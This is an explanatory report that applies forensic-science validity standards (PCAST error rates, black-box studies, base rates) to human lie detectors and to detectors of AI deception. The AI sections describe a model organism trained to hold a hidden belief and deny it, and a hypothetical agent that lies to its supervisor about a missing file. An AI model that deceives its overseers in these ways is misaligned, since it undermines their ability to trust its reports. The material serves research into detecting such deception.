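# Foundational validity of AI tools that claim to detect deception, intent and emotion

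## What forensic reviewers mean by validity, and the AI tools in question

In American reviews of forensic science, a method has foundational validity when empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. President Obama's scientific advisers set out the term in 2016 to judge techniques such as fingerprint, hair and bite-mark comparison, which courts had accepted for decades, often without anyone having measured their error rates. The same question arises for software that claims to read emotions, catch liars or spot people who mean harm, and for newer tools that researchers build to find out whether an AI system is lying. In this report, "detector" refers to any tool that outputs a judgement or score that a person or an AI model is lying, means harm, feels an emotion or hides a goal.

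### How DNA testing put older methods in doubt

Doubts about forensic methods began with DNA evidence. When prosecutors first used it in the late 1980s, laboratories had no validated rules for deciding when two patterns matched, and in 1989 a New York judge excluded it from a murder case after a fifteen-week hearing. Scientists then developed reliable procedures for analyzing DNA from a single person, and lawyers began using them to re-examine old convictions. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), states that DNA had by then exonerated 342 defendants, including 20 who had been sentenced to death. Roughly half of those convictions rested in part on expert testimony that used untested methods or claimed accuracy without scientific support. Santae Tribble spent more than twenty years in prison for murder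 after an FBI analyst testified that a hair from a stocking mask matched his. DNA testing later showed that none of the 13 hairs from the mask was his and that one came from a dog.

In such cases, DNA provided an answer that did not depend on the method. An examiner who makes a mistake comparing hairs under a microscope will ordinarily never find out.

In November 2005 Congress ordered a study of forensic science, after a Senate committee noted that there was extensive analysis of the needs of DNA work but almost none of the needs of other forensic fields. The resulting National Research Council report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific source consistently and with high certainty. The council did not expect trials to resolve the problem, because judges seldom excluded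 prosecution experts. In 2015 Obama asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what more could usefully be done on the scientific side. PCAST found that courts needed a clear account of what scientific validity requires, and that someone had to evaluate particular methods against that standard.

### Validity of the method, validity in the case

Under PCAST's definition of foundational validity, a method is repeatable if the same examiner, given samples from the same sources again, reaches the same result with a known probability. It is reproducible if different examiners reach the same result, also with a known probability. It is accurate if examiners get the right answer with known probabilities, both when two samples share a source and when they do not. Accuracy is a separate requirement because examiners who all make the same mistake still produce reproducible results.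 The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for federal judges, warns that statisticians often use "reliability" to mean only consistency, while the Supreme Court has used it to mean trustworthiness.

Foundational validity depends on the intended use, so a method can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Comparing two bullets might be good enough to show that they came from the same make and model of gun, but not nearly good enough to show that they came from the same gun.

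Validity as applied means that, in a particular case, a valid method was carried out reliably and its result was reported without overstatement. PCAST sets two conditions. First, the examiner must have shown in tests that he or she can apply the method, and must actually have applied it, with notes and results open to other scientists. Second, the examiner's testimony must not claim more than the evidence supports. If studies put a method's false positive rate at 1 in 50, an expert should not imply that it does better. The National Academies guide gives the example of a badly smudged fingerprint. Even if the method is sound and the examiner capable, nobody knows the chance of error when the print is worse than any on which researchers have tested the method. The distinction between foundational validity and validity as applied follows Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires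 "reliable principles and methods" and, separately, their reliable application to the facts.

### Judgement, and how to test it

How one establishes foundational validity depends on how much a method relies on human judgement. PCAST calls a method objective when each step is defined in such standardised and quantifiable terms that a machine, or a person using little or no judgement, could carry it out. In a subjective method, important steps rest on human judgement, such as which features of a print to examine or how similar two marks must be before the examiner declares a common source. For example, to establish drunkenness, courts once relied on police officers' descriptions of how a suspect behaved and whether his breath smelled of alcohol. Chemical tests later replaced those impressions with a measurement.

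Researchers can check an objective method one step at a time. They cannot do this with a subjective method, because the examiner makes the decision mentally, a process PCAST likens to a black box. (A neural network is hard to classify this way, since a machine performs every step but its makers may be unable to say what the steps are.) To test a subjective method, researchers run a black-box study. They give many examiners many separate problems to which only the researchers know the answers, and record how often the examiners are wrong. An FBI study of fingerprint comparison, which PCAST holds up as a model, involved 169 examiners and 744 pairs of prints.

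The problems in a study have to resemble those of real practice. The results apply only to the kinds of problems tested, as PCAST (2017) stressed in an addendum that answered its critics. A trial on DNA mixtures in which the suspect contributed 20 percent of the material does not show how well the method works when the suspect contributed 1 percent.

AI researchers often use "black-box" to mean testing a model without access to its internals. The forensic term doesn't imply that restriction, so researchers can run a black-box study on a detector that looks inside a model, provided someone knows the right answers.

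Ground truth is the correct answer for each test case, known independently of the detector. Ordinary casework does not provide it. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, reasoning that the bureau had made 11 million identifications over 11 years and knew of only one mistake. As PCAST objected, the figure assumes that every mistake came to light.

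### Counting the errors

Suppose that a detector judges 200 people, 20 of whom are lying. All the numbers are invented.

| | Flagged as lying | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of liars the detector flags. In the table, it flags 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of honest people it wrongly flags, which here is 18 out of 180, or 10 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of honest people the detector correctly clears. Here, the average of 0.80 and 0.90 is 0.85, while tossing a coin would give 0.5.

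The share of right answers can be misleading when few of the people tested are lying. The detector gets 178 of the 200 people right, which is 89 percent. A tool that cleared everybody would get 180 right, or 90 percent, and so would appear better. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, because it would catch no liars.

Now take only the 34 people whom the detector flags. Sixteen of them are lying, so the predictive value, the chance that a flagged case really is what the detector says it is, comes to 47 percent. More than half of the accusations are false, even though the detector wrongly accuses only one honest person in ten. The cause is the base rate, meaning how common lying is among the people examined, which is 10 percent in the table. PCAST gives the relation as a formula. With *S* for sensitivity, *F* for the false positive rate and *p* for the base rate,

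predictive value = (*S*/*F*) / (*S*/*F* + (1 − *p*)/*p*).

For the table, *S*/*F* is 8 and (1 − *p*)/*p* is 9, so the predictive value is 8/17, the same 47 percent. With the detector's error rates unchanged, the predictive value rises to 8/9, or 89 percent, if half the people lie. If one person in a hundred lies, it falls to 8/107, about 7 percent, which means more than nine in ten of the people flagged are honest.

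The prosecutor's fallacy is the common mistake of confusing the false positive rate with the chance that a flagged person is innocent. The National Academies guide illustrates it with blood types. Suppose the blood at a crime scene is A positive, a type that 30 percent of people have. An innocent person has a 30 percent chance of matching. But in a population of a million, 300,000 people match, nearly all by coincidence, so if the match is the only evidence, any one of them is almost certainly innocent.

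Many detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more liars but also flags more honest people, so sensitivity means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Both figures are estimates from a limited number of trials. PCAST calculates that if a study finds no false positives in 100 independent tests, the true rate could still reasonably be as high as 3 percent. If it finds none in 10 tests, the true rate could be as high as 26 percent.

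### What the detectors take in and put out

Emotion readers usually work from video of a person's face or a recording of their voice, sometimes with a measure of pulse or sweating. Software extracts measurements such as the position of the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth, or the pitch and pace of speech. A model trained on labelled examples then turns these into the name of a feeling, such as "angry", or a score for its strength, such as how agitated the person is. Ground truth would be what the person felt, which may differ from what their face showed.

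Tools that judge whether people are lying or mean harm descend from the polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Newer tools analyse video of the face, eye movements, the voice or the words of the answers, and give a verdict of truthful or deceptive, or a score in between. Others need no interview. Their software searches video of people in a public place for behaviour that its makers associate with hostile intent, and alerts a guard to stop someone. To check a lie verdict, a tester must know that the statement was false and that the speaker knew it. Checking an alert about intent requires knowing of a plan that the person may never have carried out.

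Some lie detectors test language models, the systems behind chatbots, rather than people. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, use a common definition under which a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. One type of detector, the probe, is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between question and answer. Researchers record these numbers while the model answers honestly and while it lies on instruction, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart. Another type of classifier uses answer probabilities instead of activations. After the suspect reply, the researcher asks a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the classifier uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" for each. A third type is the judge, usually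 a second language model, which reads the chain of thought, the written reasoning that the first model produces before its answer. Each detector outputs either a verdict, lie or not, or a score that a threshold turns into one.

Cooney and colleagues give an example of what a judge might find. They trained a model to hold a secret belief that its user is a woman. When the user asks it to translate a sentence into French, the model reasons that it should choose feminine endings, and does so. When the user asks outright whether the model thinks she is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then denies it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour a model organism, and use it to test detectors.

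Detectors that learn from examples need a rule for labelling them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one such detector. Each example contains a question and the model's reply, and some versions add a short numerical summary of the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. An example is labelled "lie" if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer where it otherwise gives the right one. The detector does not see the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, because an order to lie there would reveal the label.

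Investigations of an AI system's intent begin after the system has done something it should not have done. Investigators want to know whether it made a mistake, acted on a habit from its training or set out to mislead someone. They examine the record of what the system did and wrote, and they can also rerun the episode with one fact changed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes this kind of test as a way to look for strategic deception, which is acting to cause a false belief in another in order to bring about some outcome. For example, an AI agent might tell its supervisor that a file is missing when it is not. Investigators can replay the task so that the agent knows the supervisor already has a copy. If the false report disappears, the agent was probably taking the supervisor's knowledge into account, but if the report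 is unchanged, habit is the more likely explanation. The investigators then write a finding about motive, which rests a good deal on their judgement.

### Three views of the evidence such tools need

PCAST holds that a method's output carries no weight as evidence until studies with known answers have measured how often the method is wrong. A more permissive view is that an imperfect detector can still be useful as one tool among several. Cooney and colleagues call this view the "weak hope" in the case of language models. Smith and colleagues raise the more basic problem that, at least for AI systems, nobody yet has the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception needed to count a detector's errors.

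## The view that error rates must be measured first

PCAST takes the strictest of the three views. It gives a declared match no weight without a measured error rate, however alike the two samples look. The National Research Council had already complained in 2009 that bite-mark and firearms evidence was reaching juries without meaningful validation or any known error rate.

### A match without an error rate

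Two samples may look alike because they share a source or by coincidence. A jury cannot choose between these explanations unless it knows how often samples from different sources match. In *U.S. v. Yee*, an early DNA case, federal judge John Potter wrote in 1991 that without this probability, jurors cannot know whether the matching patterns are as common as pictures with two eyes or as unusual as the Mona Lisa.

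Under the formula for predictive value, a match multiplies the odds that the samples share a source by *S*/*F*, the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Suppose that hair examiners declare a match for 90 percent of pairs from the same head. If they also declare a match for 90 percent of pairs from different heads, *S*/*F* is 1 and a match leaves the odds unchanged. If they declare a match for only 1 percent of pairs from different heads, *S*/*F* is 90, and a match turns even odds into 90 to 1. Someone who doesn't know *F* can't tell which of these situations applies.

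PCAST treats a match with no measured error rate as having no probative value, rather than an unknown value, because jurors are likely to underestimate the rate. It cites a study in which mock jurors put the false positive rate of fingerprint comparison at 1 in 5.5 million, thousands of times lower than the rates that researchers have measured. An expert who says "match" without giving a rate leaves jurors to supply their own. So "no probative value" is best read as a rule that whoever wants to use the method must produce its error rate. The rule applies to trials, and PCAST accepts that detectives looking for a suspect may follow leads from exploratory techniques.

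Many examiners preferred to rely on their years of practice. PCAST accepts that experience is useful for some judgments. A surgeon, for example, may well be able to judge from experience whether a colleague acted properly in the operating theatre. But how often hairs from two strangers look the same has to be counted. Casework can't provide that count, and without feedback on their mistakes examiners have little chance to improve.

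Certification, accreditation, written protocols and codes of ethics cannot substitute for measured error rates, because pseudoscientific fields have them too. Regular proficiency tests could expose weak examiners, but only if the problems are hard, and the president of the leading American testing firm told a federal commission in 2015 that "Easy tests are favored by the community." PCAST remarks that consensus among bite-mark examiners in favor of their own method means little. The association of firearms examiners had a written standard, but it relied on the examiner's own confidence. Two marks shared an origin if they were in "sufficient agreement", which meant that the examiner was convinced a different origin was extremely unlikely.

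PCAST applied its criteria to six methods and reviewed the Justice Department's defence of a seventh. DNA analysis of a single person's sample passed easily, because scientists had measured the reliability of every step. Linking a shoeprint to one particular shoe failed, because nobody had run a suitable black-box study. For complex mixtures of several people's DNA, PCAST rejected interpretation by examiners' judgement. It welcomed software that interprets these mixtures by fixed rules, but found good evidence for some programs only on mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA.

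### Bite marks

A bite-mark examiner first decides whether an injury is a human bite and then compares it with a model of the suspect's teeth. The comparison makes sense only if front teeth differ enough to tell people apart and skin records the differences. To support the first assumption, practitioners had a widely cited 1984 paper, in which researchers measured 12 features in each of 397 wax bites and concluded that the chance of two bites agreeing on all of them was less than one in six trillion. The researchers assumed, without evidence, that the features were unrelated to each other, and they never compared the bites directly. In a 2010 study, other researchers laser-scanned 344 dental casts and found 32 matches on five teeth, although the older model had put the chance of finding even one at less than one in a million.

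Skin also records tooth marks poorly. Experimenters who made bites on live pigs and human cadavers found that the marks were distorted in all directions. In one experiment, the same teeth left inconsistent marks from one bite to the next.

Bite-mark examiners often disagree about whether an injury is a bite. In a study by the American Board of Forensic Odontology, 38 board-certified examiners judged photographs of 100 injuries. They had to say whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion, whether the injury was a human bite, and whether they could make out distinct features such as toothmarks. On the first question, all 38 agreed in only 4 cases, and at least 90 percent agreed in only 20. Agreement reached 90 percent on all three questions in just 8 cases. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, but low agreement limits accuracy, because when two examiners give opposite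 answers about whether the same injury is a bite, one of them is wrong.

In a smaller Australian study, fifteen forensic dentists examined six marks, five of them confirmed as bites by living victims. Those with 21 or more years of experience tended to disagree most widely about whether a mark came from human teeth.

Few studies have tested whether examiners can identify who made a bite mark. PCAST reports that false positive rates in these studies were typically above 10 percent and sometimes far higher. In the earliest, from 1975, two examiners tried to match photographs of bites in pigskin to the dental models of 24 volunteers. They chose the wrong person for 28 percent of the photographs taken immediately after the bite and 84 percent of those taken a day later.

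Several studies of bite-mark comparison were easier than real casework because they used a closed set, a line-up that always includes the true source. An examiner can do well on a closed set by picking the closest dental model every time. In a real case, the biter may be someone the police have never considered, and then the closest model belongs to an innocent person. In a 2001 study, 32 certified examiners compared four bites with seven dental models that included the four true sources. Even so, they rated 11 percent of the comparisons with a wrong model as a possible match or better.

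In a 2010 experiment that came closer to casework, researchers used a biting machine to mark live pigs with the teeth of three people, A, B and D. They then gave the examiners models of the teeth of A, B and a different person, C. When the bite was D's, the right answer was "none of the above", but the certified examiners attributed it to A, B or C 17 percent of the time. The figure is rough because only nine certified examiners took part. A closed-set test, in which the biter is always among the choices, cannot reveal this kind of error.

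PCAST concluded that bite-mark analysis was far from meeting the standard and advised against spending much money on trying to make it valid. Some practitioners feared that prosecutors would lose cases without it. PCAST replied that the scientific solution was to develop a valid method.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, later did its own review. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023) found a lack of support for each of the field's key premises: that each person's teeth are unique, that skin records this uniqueness accurately, and that examiners' techniques can capture and interpret it. NIST made only minor changes to the draft after public comment.

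### Hair, and what the 11 percent means

The bite-mark experiments mostly used bites made for the research, but FBI scientists checked hair comparisons from real cases. In 2002 they reported mitochondrial DNA tests on 170 samples from old cases in which the bureau's examiners had compared hairs under a microscope. The examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable in 80 instances. The DNA showed that in 9 of those 80, or 11 percent, the hairs came from different people.

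This 11 percent is the share of matches that were wrong, or 100 percent minus the predictive value of 89 percent (71 out of 80). The false positive rate is a different measure, the share of all pairs from different people that were wrongly called matches.

The false positive rate is the 9 wrong matches divided by all different-source pairs, meaning those 9 plus the pairs that examiners correctly told apart. The Justice Department noted that the FBI paper does not give the number correctly told apart, and PCAST agreed. Only a minimum rate can be estimated. If all 90 samples other than the 80 matches were correct exclusions, the rate within this collection would be 9 in 99, or about 9 percent. If fewer were, the rate would be higher. This calculation treats each sample as one comparison, and it would apply to hair casework in general only if the collection was typical.

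PCAST still regards the 11 percent as the more important number, because it shows how often a match in real casework pointed to the wrong person. That reasoning holds for the cases in the study, but the figure does not carry over to other cases because it depends on how often the police already had the right suspect. The odds that a match was correct were 71 to 9, or about 7.9 to 1, which equals *S*/*F* multiplied by the odds, before the microscopic examination, that the hair came from the suspect. If half the hairs came from the suspect, *S*/*F* was about 7.9 and the examiners' judgments were informative. If 89 percent did, *S*/*F* was 1, and the examiners would have been right just as often by declaring every pair a match.

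The Justice Department relied on research with the opposite weakness. In 1974 a single examiner made 370,230 comparisons of hairs from different people and failed to distinguish only nine pairs, a rate below 1 in 40,000. But the examiner knew that all the pairs came from different people, and anyone who knows that can get a perfect score by always finding a difference. In 1990 two scientists from the Canadian police ran a similar study that also included pairs of hairs from the same head. Their examiners made no false matches, but of the 15 pairs from the same head, both examiners recognised only two.

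A 1978 study by the same researcher was closer to casework. He gave each of three trainees a hair and asked them to find any matches among 100 others. Half of the six matches they declared were wrong. Three errors in 300 comparisons is a false positive rate of 1 percent, some 400 times the rate in the 1974 study.

Without a measured error rate, little restrained what examiners said in court. In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began to review testimony on hair comparisons in more than 3,000 cases. The first results, released in 2015, showed that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95 percent of the cases where prosecutors used their testimony to inculpate a defendant at trial. A witness can exaggerate a match that is correct, so this figure is not the share of matches that were wrong. Such testimony is a failure of validity as applied, in addition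 to the lack of evidence that the method works.

### Fingerprints, a valid method that makes mistakes

A method can meet PCAST's standard for foundational validity without being perfect, but its error rate must have been measured. PCAST found that fingerprint comparison met the standard, though for most of the method's history nobody had measured its error rate. Police had used fingerprints for about a century when the Justice Department called them "infallible" in 1984. Twenty years later, an FBI examiner said with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. The Spanish authorities could not confirm the identification, which turned out to be wrong.

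After the National Research Council's criticism, FBI scientists and their collaborators ran the black-box study with 169 examiners. They made the different-source pairs difficult by searching each crime-scene print against a database of 58 million fingerprints and choosing one of the closest results, because such searches can bring innocent people under suspicion. The examiners reached a conclusion on 3,628 of these pairs and wrongly declared an identification in 6, or 0.17 percent. They correctly identified 92.5 percent of the pairs that shared a source.

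With only six errors, luck matters, so PCAST wants juries to hear an upper bound as well. By convention, this is the rate *F* at which a study of the same size would produce six errors or fewer only 5 percent of the time. Adding up the chances of zero, one, two and so on up to six errors gives the equation

Σ C(3628, *k*) · *F*^*k* · (1 − *F*)^(3628 − *k*) = 0.05, summed over *k* = 0 to 6,

where C(3628, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 3,628 comparisons go wrong. Because *F* is very small, the sum depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, λ = 3628*F*, and the equation becomes

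e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + λ³/3! + λ⁴/4! + λ⁵/5! + λ⁶/6!) = 0.05.

The solution is λ ≈ 11.84. If the true rate produced about twelve errors on average, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing six or fewer. Dividing 11.84 by 3,628 gives 0.0033, or 1 in 306.

In 2014, the Miami-Dade police completed the only other suitable study that PCAST could find. Examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons, an estimated rate of 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The result was much worse even though the test should have been easier, because the researchers had not searched a database for similar prints. They suspected that 35 of the 42 errors were clerical, and excluding those would lower the estimate to 1 in 137. PCAST rejected this adjustment because researchers should not exclude errors after seeing the results. Clerical errors in casework can also incriminate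 innocent people.

The best estimates from the two studies differ by a factor of 25. PCAST recommended telling jurors the upper bound from each study instead of averaging the estimates. It also recommended telling them that the examiners knew they were being tested, so the error rate in casework may be higher.

Later results are closer to the FBI's first figure. In 2012 the same team reported retesting 75 of the examiners on some of the same pairs after about seven months. The examiners made no false identifications in 476 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, even though the researchers had deliberately included four pairs that the same examiners had got wrong before. The upper bound on the false identification rate from that smaller set is 1 in 160. In a larger study that Hicklin and colleagues published in 2025, 156 examiners compared prints with candidates from the FBI's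 current database. False identifications made up 0.2 percent of the responses to pairs from different people, and one participant made most of them.

Many laboratories have a second examiner check each identification. The Justice Department suggested to PCAST that the two examiners' error rates could be multiplied, which would turn 1 in 306 into roughly 1 in 94,000. This works only if the examiners' mistakes are unrelated. Both examiners may misjudge the same difficult print, and PCAST held that any claimed benefit of a second check must be measured separately.

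The second examiner often also knows what the first one decided, and that knowledge can change the verdict. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five examiners pairs of prints that they had matched in real cases five years earlier. The researchers led them to believe the prints were the ones from the Madrid error, but told them to ignore this. Four of the five no longer called the prints a match. Five people are too few to measure the strength of the effect, but PCAST took it seriously enough to say that examiners should disclose what else they knew about a case.

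### Why one good study of firearms was not enough

Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. They had long reported near-perfect accuracy and could cite studies to support it, but many of those studies used closed sets. False-positive rates differ greatly between study designs. The table gives false positives as a share of conclusive answers, using totals that PCAST compiled.

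| Design | False positives | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed set (four studies) | 2 of 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| Partly open set (Miami-Dade) | 4 of 192 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 21 |
| Independent comparisons (Ames Laboratory) | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

In the closed-set studies, examiners matched bullets or cartridge cases to a few guns, knowing or guessing that each one had a match. The head of the Defense Department's forensic centre compared these tests to a Sudoku puzzle, in which each answer helps with the next. He was dissatisfied with them and paid for a better study by the Ames Laboratory, which has no ties to law enforcement. The laboratory gave 218 examiners 15 separate problems each, and in ten of them the cartridge case came from a different gun. The study's false positive rate was more than 70 times that of the closed-set studies.

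The examiners in the Ames study also answered "inconclusive" in about a third of the different-source comparisons. PCAST leaves these answers out when it calculates error rates, because the evidence against a defendant usually comes from a definite answer. It gives the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. The method's error rate is 1 percent if all the tests are counted, but 100 percent if only the definite answers are.

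PCAST considered the Ames study well designed but did not call firearms comparison foundationally valid. Its criteria require suitable studies by more than one group, and at that time there was only one, which had not appeared in a scientific journal. The fingerprint studies show the reason for this requirement, though practitioners objected to the report's strictness. If the FBI's study had been the only one, jurors would have heard that the false positive rate might be as high as 1 in 306, without knowing that another group of examiners, on an apparently easier test, could have a rate more than ten times higher.

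Scientists dispute how to interpret later firearms experiments. In *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence*, Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2024) criticise the statistics in a 2023 experiment on cartridge cases.

### Four guidelines for judging a method

An error rate is of limited use to a judge who does not know whether the test that produced it was sound. Faigman, Scurich and Albright (2023), in *Scientific Guidelines for Evaluating the Validity of Forensic Feature-Comparison Methods*, offer courts a broader way to judge the evidence. They modeled it on the Bradford Hill guidelines, which epidemiologists use to decide whether, for example, a chemical causes a disease. They observe that applied sciences such as medicine usually begin with a discovery about nature, followed by a theory of how the process works and fails, an invention, and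 tests of whether the invention does what its makers predicted. Most forensic methods were developed without the early stages.

Their first guideline is plausibility, which requires a sound reason to expect the method to work. Bite-mark comparison fails this test because the research does not support its assumptions about teeth and skin. Plausibility alone is not enough. It is quite believable that guns leave distinctive marks, but this does not show how well examiners can read them.

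A well-designed study needs construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure and not something that accompanies it. It also needs external validity, meaning that its results hold under the conditions of real use. The closed-set firearms studies fall short on both. They measured how well people can sort a small group of bullets when every bullet has a match, but in real cases a bullet may have none.

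Replication is the third guideline. Other researchers, preferably with no stake in the result, should be able to repeat the work and reach similar conclusions. PCAST applied the same requirement to firearms analysis.

The last guideline is to have a valid way to reason from groups to the individual case. A study gives the frequency of errors over many comparisons, but a witness testifies about one bullet and one gun. In the Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Each examiner had ten different-source problems, so those five were wrong in about 20 of 50, or 40 percent. The other 213 made two errors in more than 2,100. The overall rate of 1.5 percent describes neither group, so a defendant needs to know which group the testifying examiner resembles.

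Faigman and colleagues do not intend the guidelines as a checklist, and they set no score at which a method becomes valid. That leaves more to a judge's discretion than PCAST's approach, under which a subjective method fails if it lacks suitable black-box studies. But the guidelines guard against a method that scores well for the wrong reason. If the deceptive speakers in a test were all filmed in one room and the honest ones in another, a lie detector could achieve a very low error rate by learning to recognise the room instead of detecting lies.

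### Methods yet to be developed

PCAST states that its approach can be applied to any forensic feature-comparison method, including "methods yet to be developed", such as the analysis of a person's microbes or internet-browsing patterns. Read literally, this covers only methods that decide whether two samples share a source, which lie detectors and emotion readers do not do. But PCAST's reasoning also applies beyond comparisons. It notes that scientists do not consider a test for pregnancy or contaminated water valid until they have measured its reliability. A detector of lies or hidden goals, like a pregnancy test, gives a verdict on a condition the user cannot see, so the user also needs to know how often the verdict is wrong.

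## The view that an imperfect detector can still be useful

Many people who work with forensic evidence rejected PCAST's demand for measured error rates. They argued that a method can be trustworthy without a black-box study, and that a fallible method still helps someone who has other evidence. Some researchers who build lie detectors for language models also hope that fallible tools will be useful. One can test that hope by calculating how much a detector adds to what its user already knows.

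### The objections to PCAST, and its answers

The FBI's *Comments* on the report are dated 20 September 2016, the day the report was released. Two months later the National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, wrote to President Obama. PCAST invited its critics to send evidence, received written responses from 26 parties, and replied in its addendum of January 2017. The Department of Justice later issued a longer critical statement, which cites court rulings from 2020, so the addendum addresses only those of the Department's arguments that other critics had already made.

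The FBI complained that PCAST had overlooked many published studies that seemed to meet its criteria. PCAST went through the more than 400 papers that its critics cited and found that it had already reviewed the vast majority. It also asked the Justice Department which studies it had missed, and in late December the Department replied that it had none to add.

Both the FBI and the prosecutors objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria, and the FBI added that PCAST never said how many studies a method needs. PCAST answered that a method should have at least two properly designed studies. It had found only one for firearms, but it left judges to decide whether that study and several imperfect ones together were enough to meet the legal standard. PCAST's approach was more flexible than the Justice Department suggested when it later called the criteria "non-severable".

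PCAST insisted that validity be established by testing examiners on realistic problems. Many forensic organisations had told it that they could establish validity without such tests, but none named another way. Hair comparison specialists conceded that nobody knew their method's error rate but denied that this made the field less scientific. PCAST considered this the central issue. Fingerprint specialists compared themselves to doctors, who often treat patients based on experience. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule of evidence requires their methods to be reliable.

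The Justice Department later suggested alternatives. It accepts each of PCAST's requirements individually, such as examiners who do not know the answers and researchers with no stake in the outcome, but denies that every study must meet them all. It points out that the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation on medical devices accepts well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience as evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the same regulation rules out random experience and unsubstantiated opinions, and because a doctor can often see whether a device has worked, while a hair examiner rarely learns that a match was wrong. The Department also cites Australian guidance that lets examiners establish validity by repeatedly getting correct results on known positive and negative samples, which amounts to a small black-box study.

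The prosecutors also argued that Rule 702 lets experts offer "technical" or "specialized" knowledge, and that the Supreme Court demands scientific validity only of scientific evidence. The Department adds that PCAST was wrong to class examiners' work as metrology, the science of measurement, because examiners don't measure anything but look at two patterns and report a conclusion in words. These arguments may matter to a judge deciding what the law requires, but they don't help a juror who wants to know how often a "match" is wrong. Researchers can count errors just as easily when examiners report their conclusions in words.

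The prosecutors also accused PCAST of bias because its co-chair, Eric Lander, sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which had long criticised these methods. PCAST did not respond to this in the addendum. But its error rates came from other people's studies, including the FBI's, and anyone can check them.

The Department relies heavily on convergent validity, the idea that imperfect studies can together support a conclusion that none could support alone. It lists about twenty firearms studies of various designs, with false positive rates from 0 to just over 1 percent. Such agreement is persuasive if the studies have different weaknesses, but several of these share the weakness of a closed-set design. A committee of firearms specialists had already defended such designs to PCAST by arguing that real casework often begins with sorting a batch of ammunition. PCAST answered that courts hear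 claims about one particular gun, and that some of these designs gave results very different from those of independent comparisons.

Some of the Department's figures are not false positive rates. In one study, examiners made 3 wrong matches and 178 correct ones, and the researchers did not report a false positive rate. The Department's 1.7 percent for that study is the share of declared matches that were wrong, which is the same kind of figure as the FBI's 11 percent for hair.

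The Department is more convincing when it says that no single error rate fits every examiner and every comparison. Examiners differ in skill, prints differ in quality, and laboratories have safeguards that the studies leave out. The Department quotes Itiel Dror, who ran the 2006 fingerprint experiment, as warning that an average rate may mislead people about a specific expert in a specific case. PCAST had accepted part of this, since it holds that a study's results apply only to the kinds of problems tested. But the argument supports measuring error rates in more detail, by difficulty and by examiner, and doesn't justify trusting an examiner whose error rate hasn't been measured.

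In a New York murder case, two competing programs for interpreting DNA mixtures disagreed about whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA, about 1 percent of the total. John Buckleton, who developed one of them, agreed that such programs need testing on different kinds of mixture. Mark Perlin, who developed the other, made a bolder argument to PCAST. He said testing was unnecessary because the mathematics made it impossible for his program to implicate the wrong person. PCAST was not persuaded. The mathematics is sound, but a program that applies it has to make assumptions about DNA profiles, and only tests can show whether those assumptions hold.

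### Leads, deterrence and confessions

PCAST's rule does not bind detectives, who can check a weak lead against phone records or an alibi and drop it if it fails. A wrong lead doesn't convict anyone, though it wastes time and may put an innocent person under suspicion for a while.

The prosecutors want to use bite-mark comparison for more than leads. They defend it as a valuable tool for judges and juries, especially in child abuse cases, where only a few people may have had access to the child. They say comparison can often exclude all but one of them. The small group does answer one criticism of the closed-set studies, because the biter probably is among the choices. But if there are four possible biters, each starts with about one chance in four of being the biter, and comparison improves on this only if examiners link the mark to the right teeth more often than to the wrong ones. The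 prosecutors give no figures for how often examiners do so.

Lie detectors are often defended as useful for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council reviewed the polygraph tests that American security agencies give to employees and applicants. People may confess during a test, or may behave better beforehand because they expect one. The council calls such effects utility and distinguishes them from validity. Security officials in several agencies told the council that the polygraph was far more useful than background checks in revealing conduct that disqualifies people.

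The council thought polygraph testing was probably of some use, though the evidence that it draws confessions was mostly anecdotal and there was little research on deterrence. It also found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one. If the inert machine is equally effective, a detector can draw confessions without detecting anything, so an agency can't cite them as proof that the detector works.

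These benefits depend on people believing in the machine, but officials who believe in it may relax other precautions. The council considered this the greater danger, and noted that the officials who set security policy take the test themselves. It also expected that evidence against a technique's validity would make the technique less useful in the long run.

### A weak hope and a strong hope for AI lie detectors

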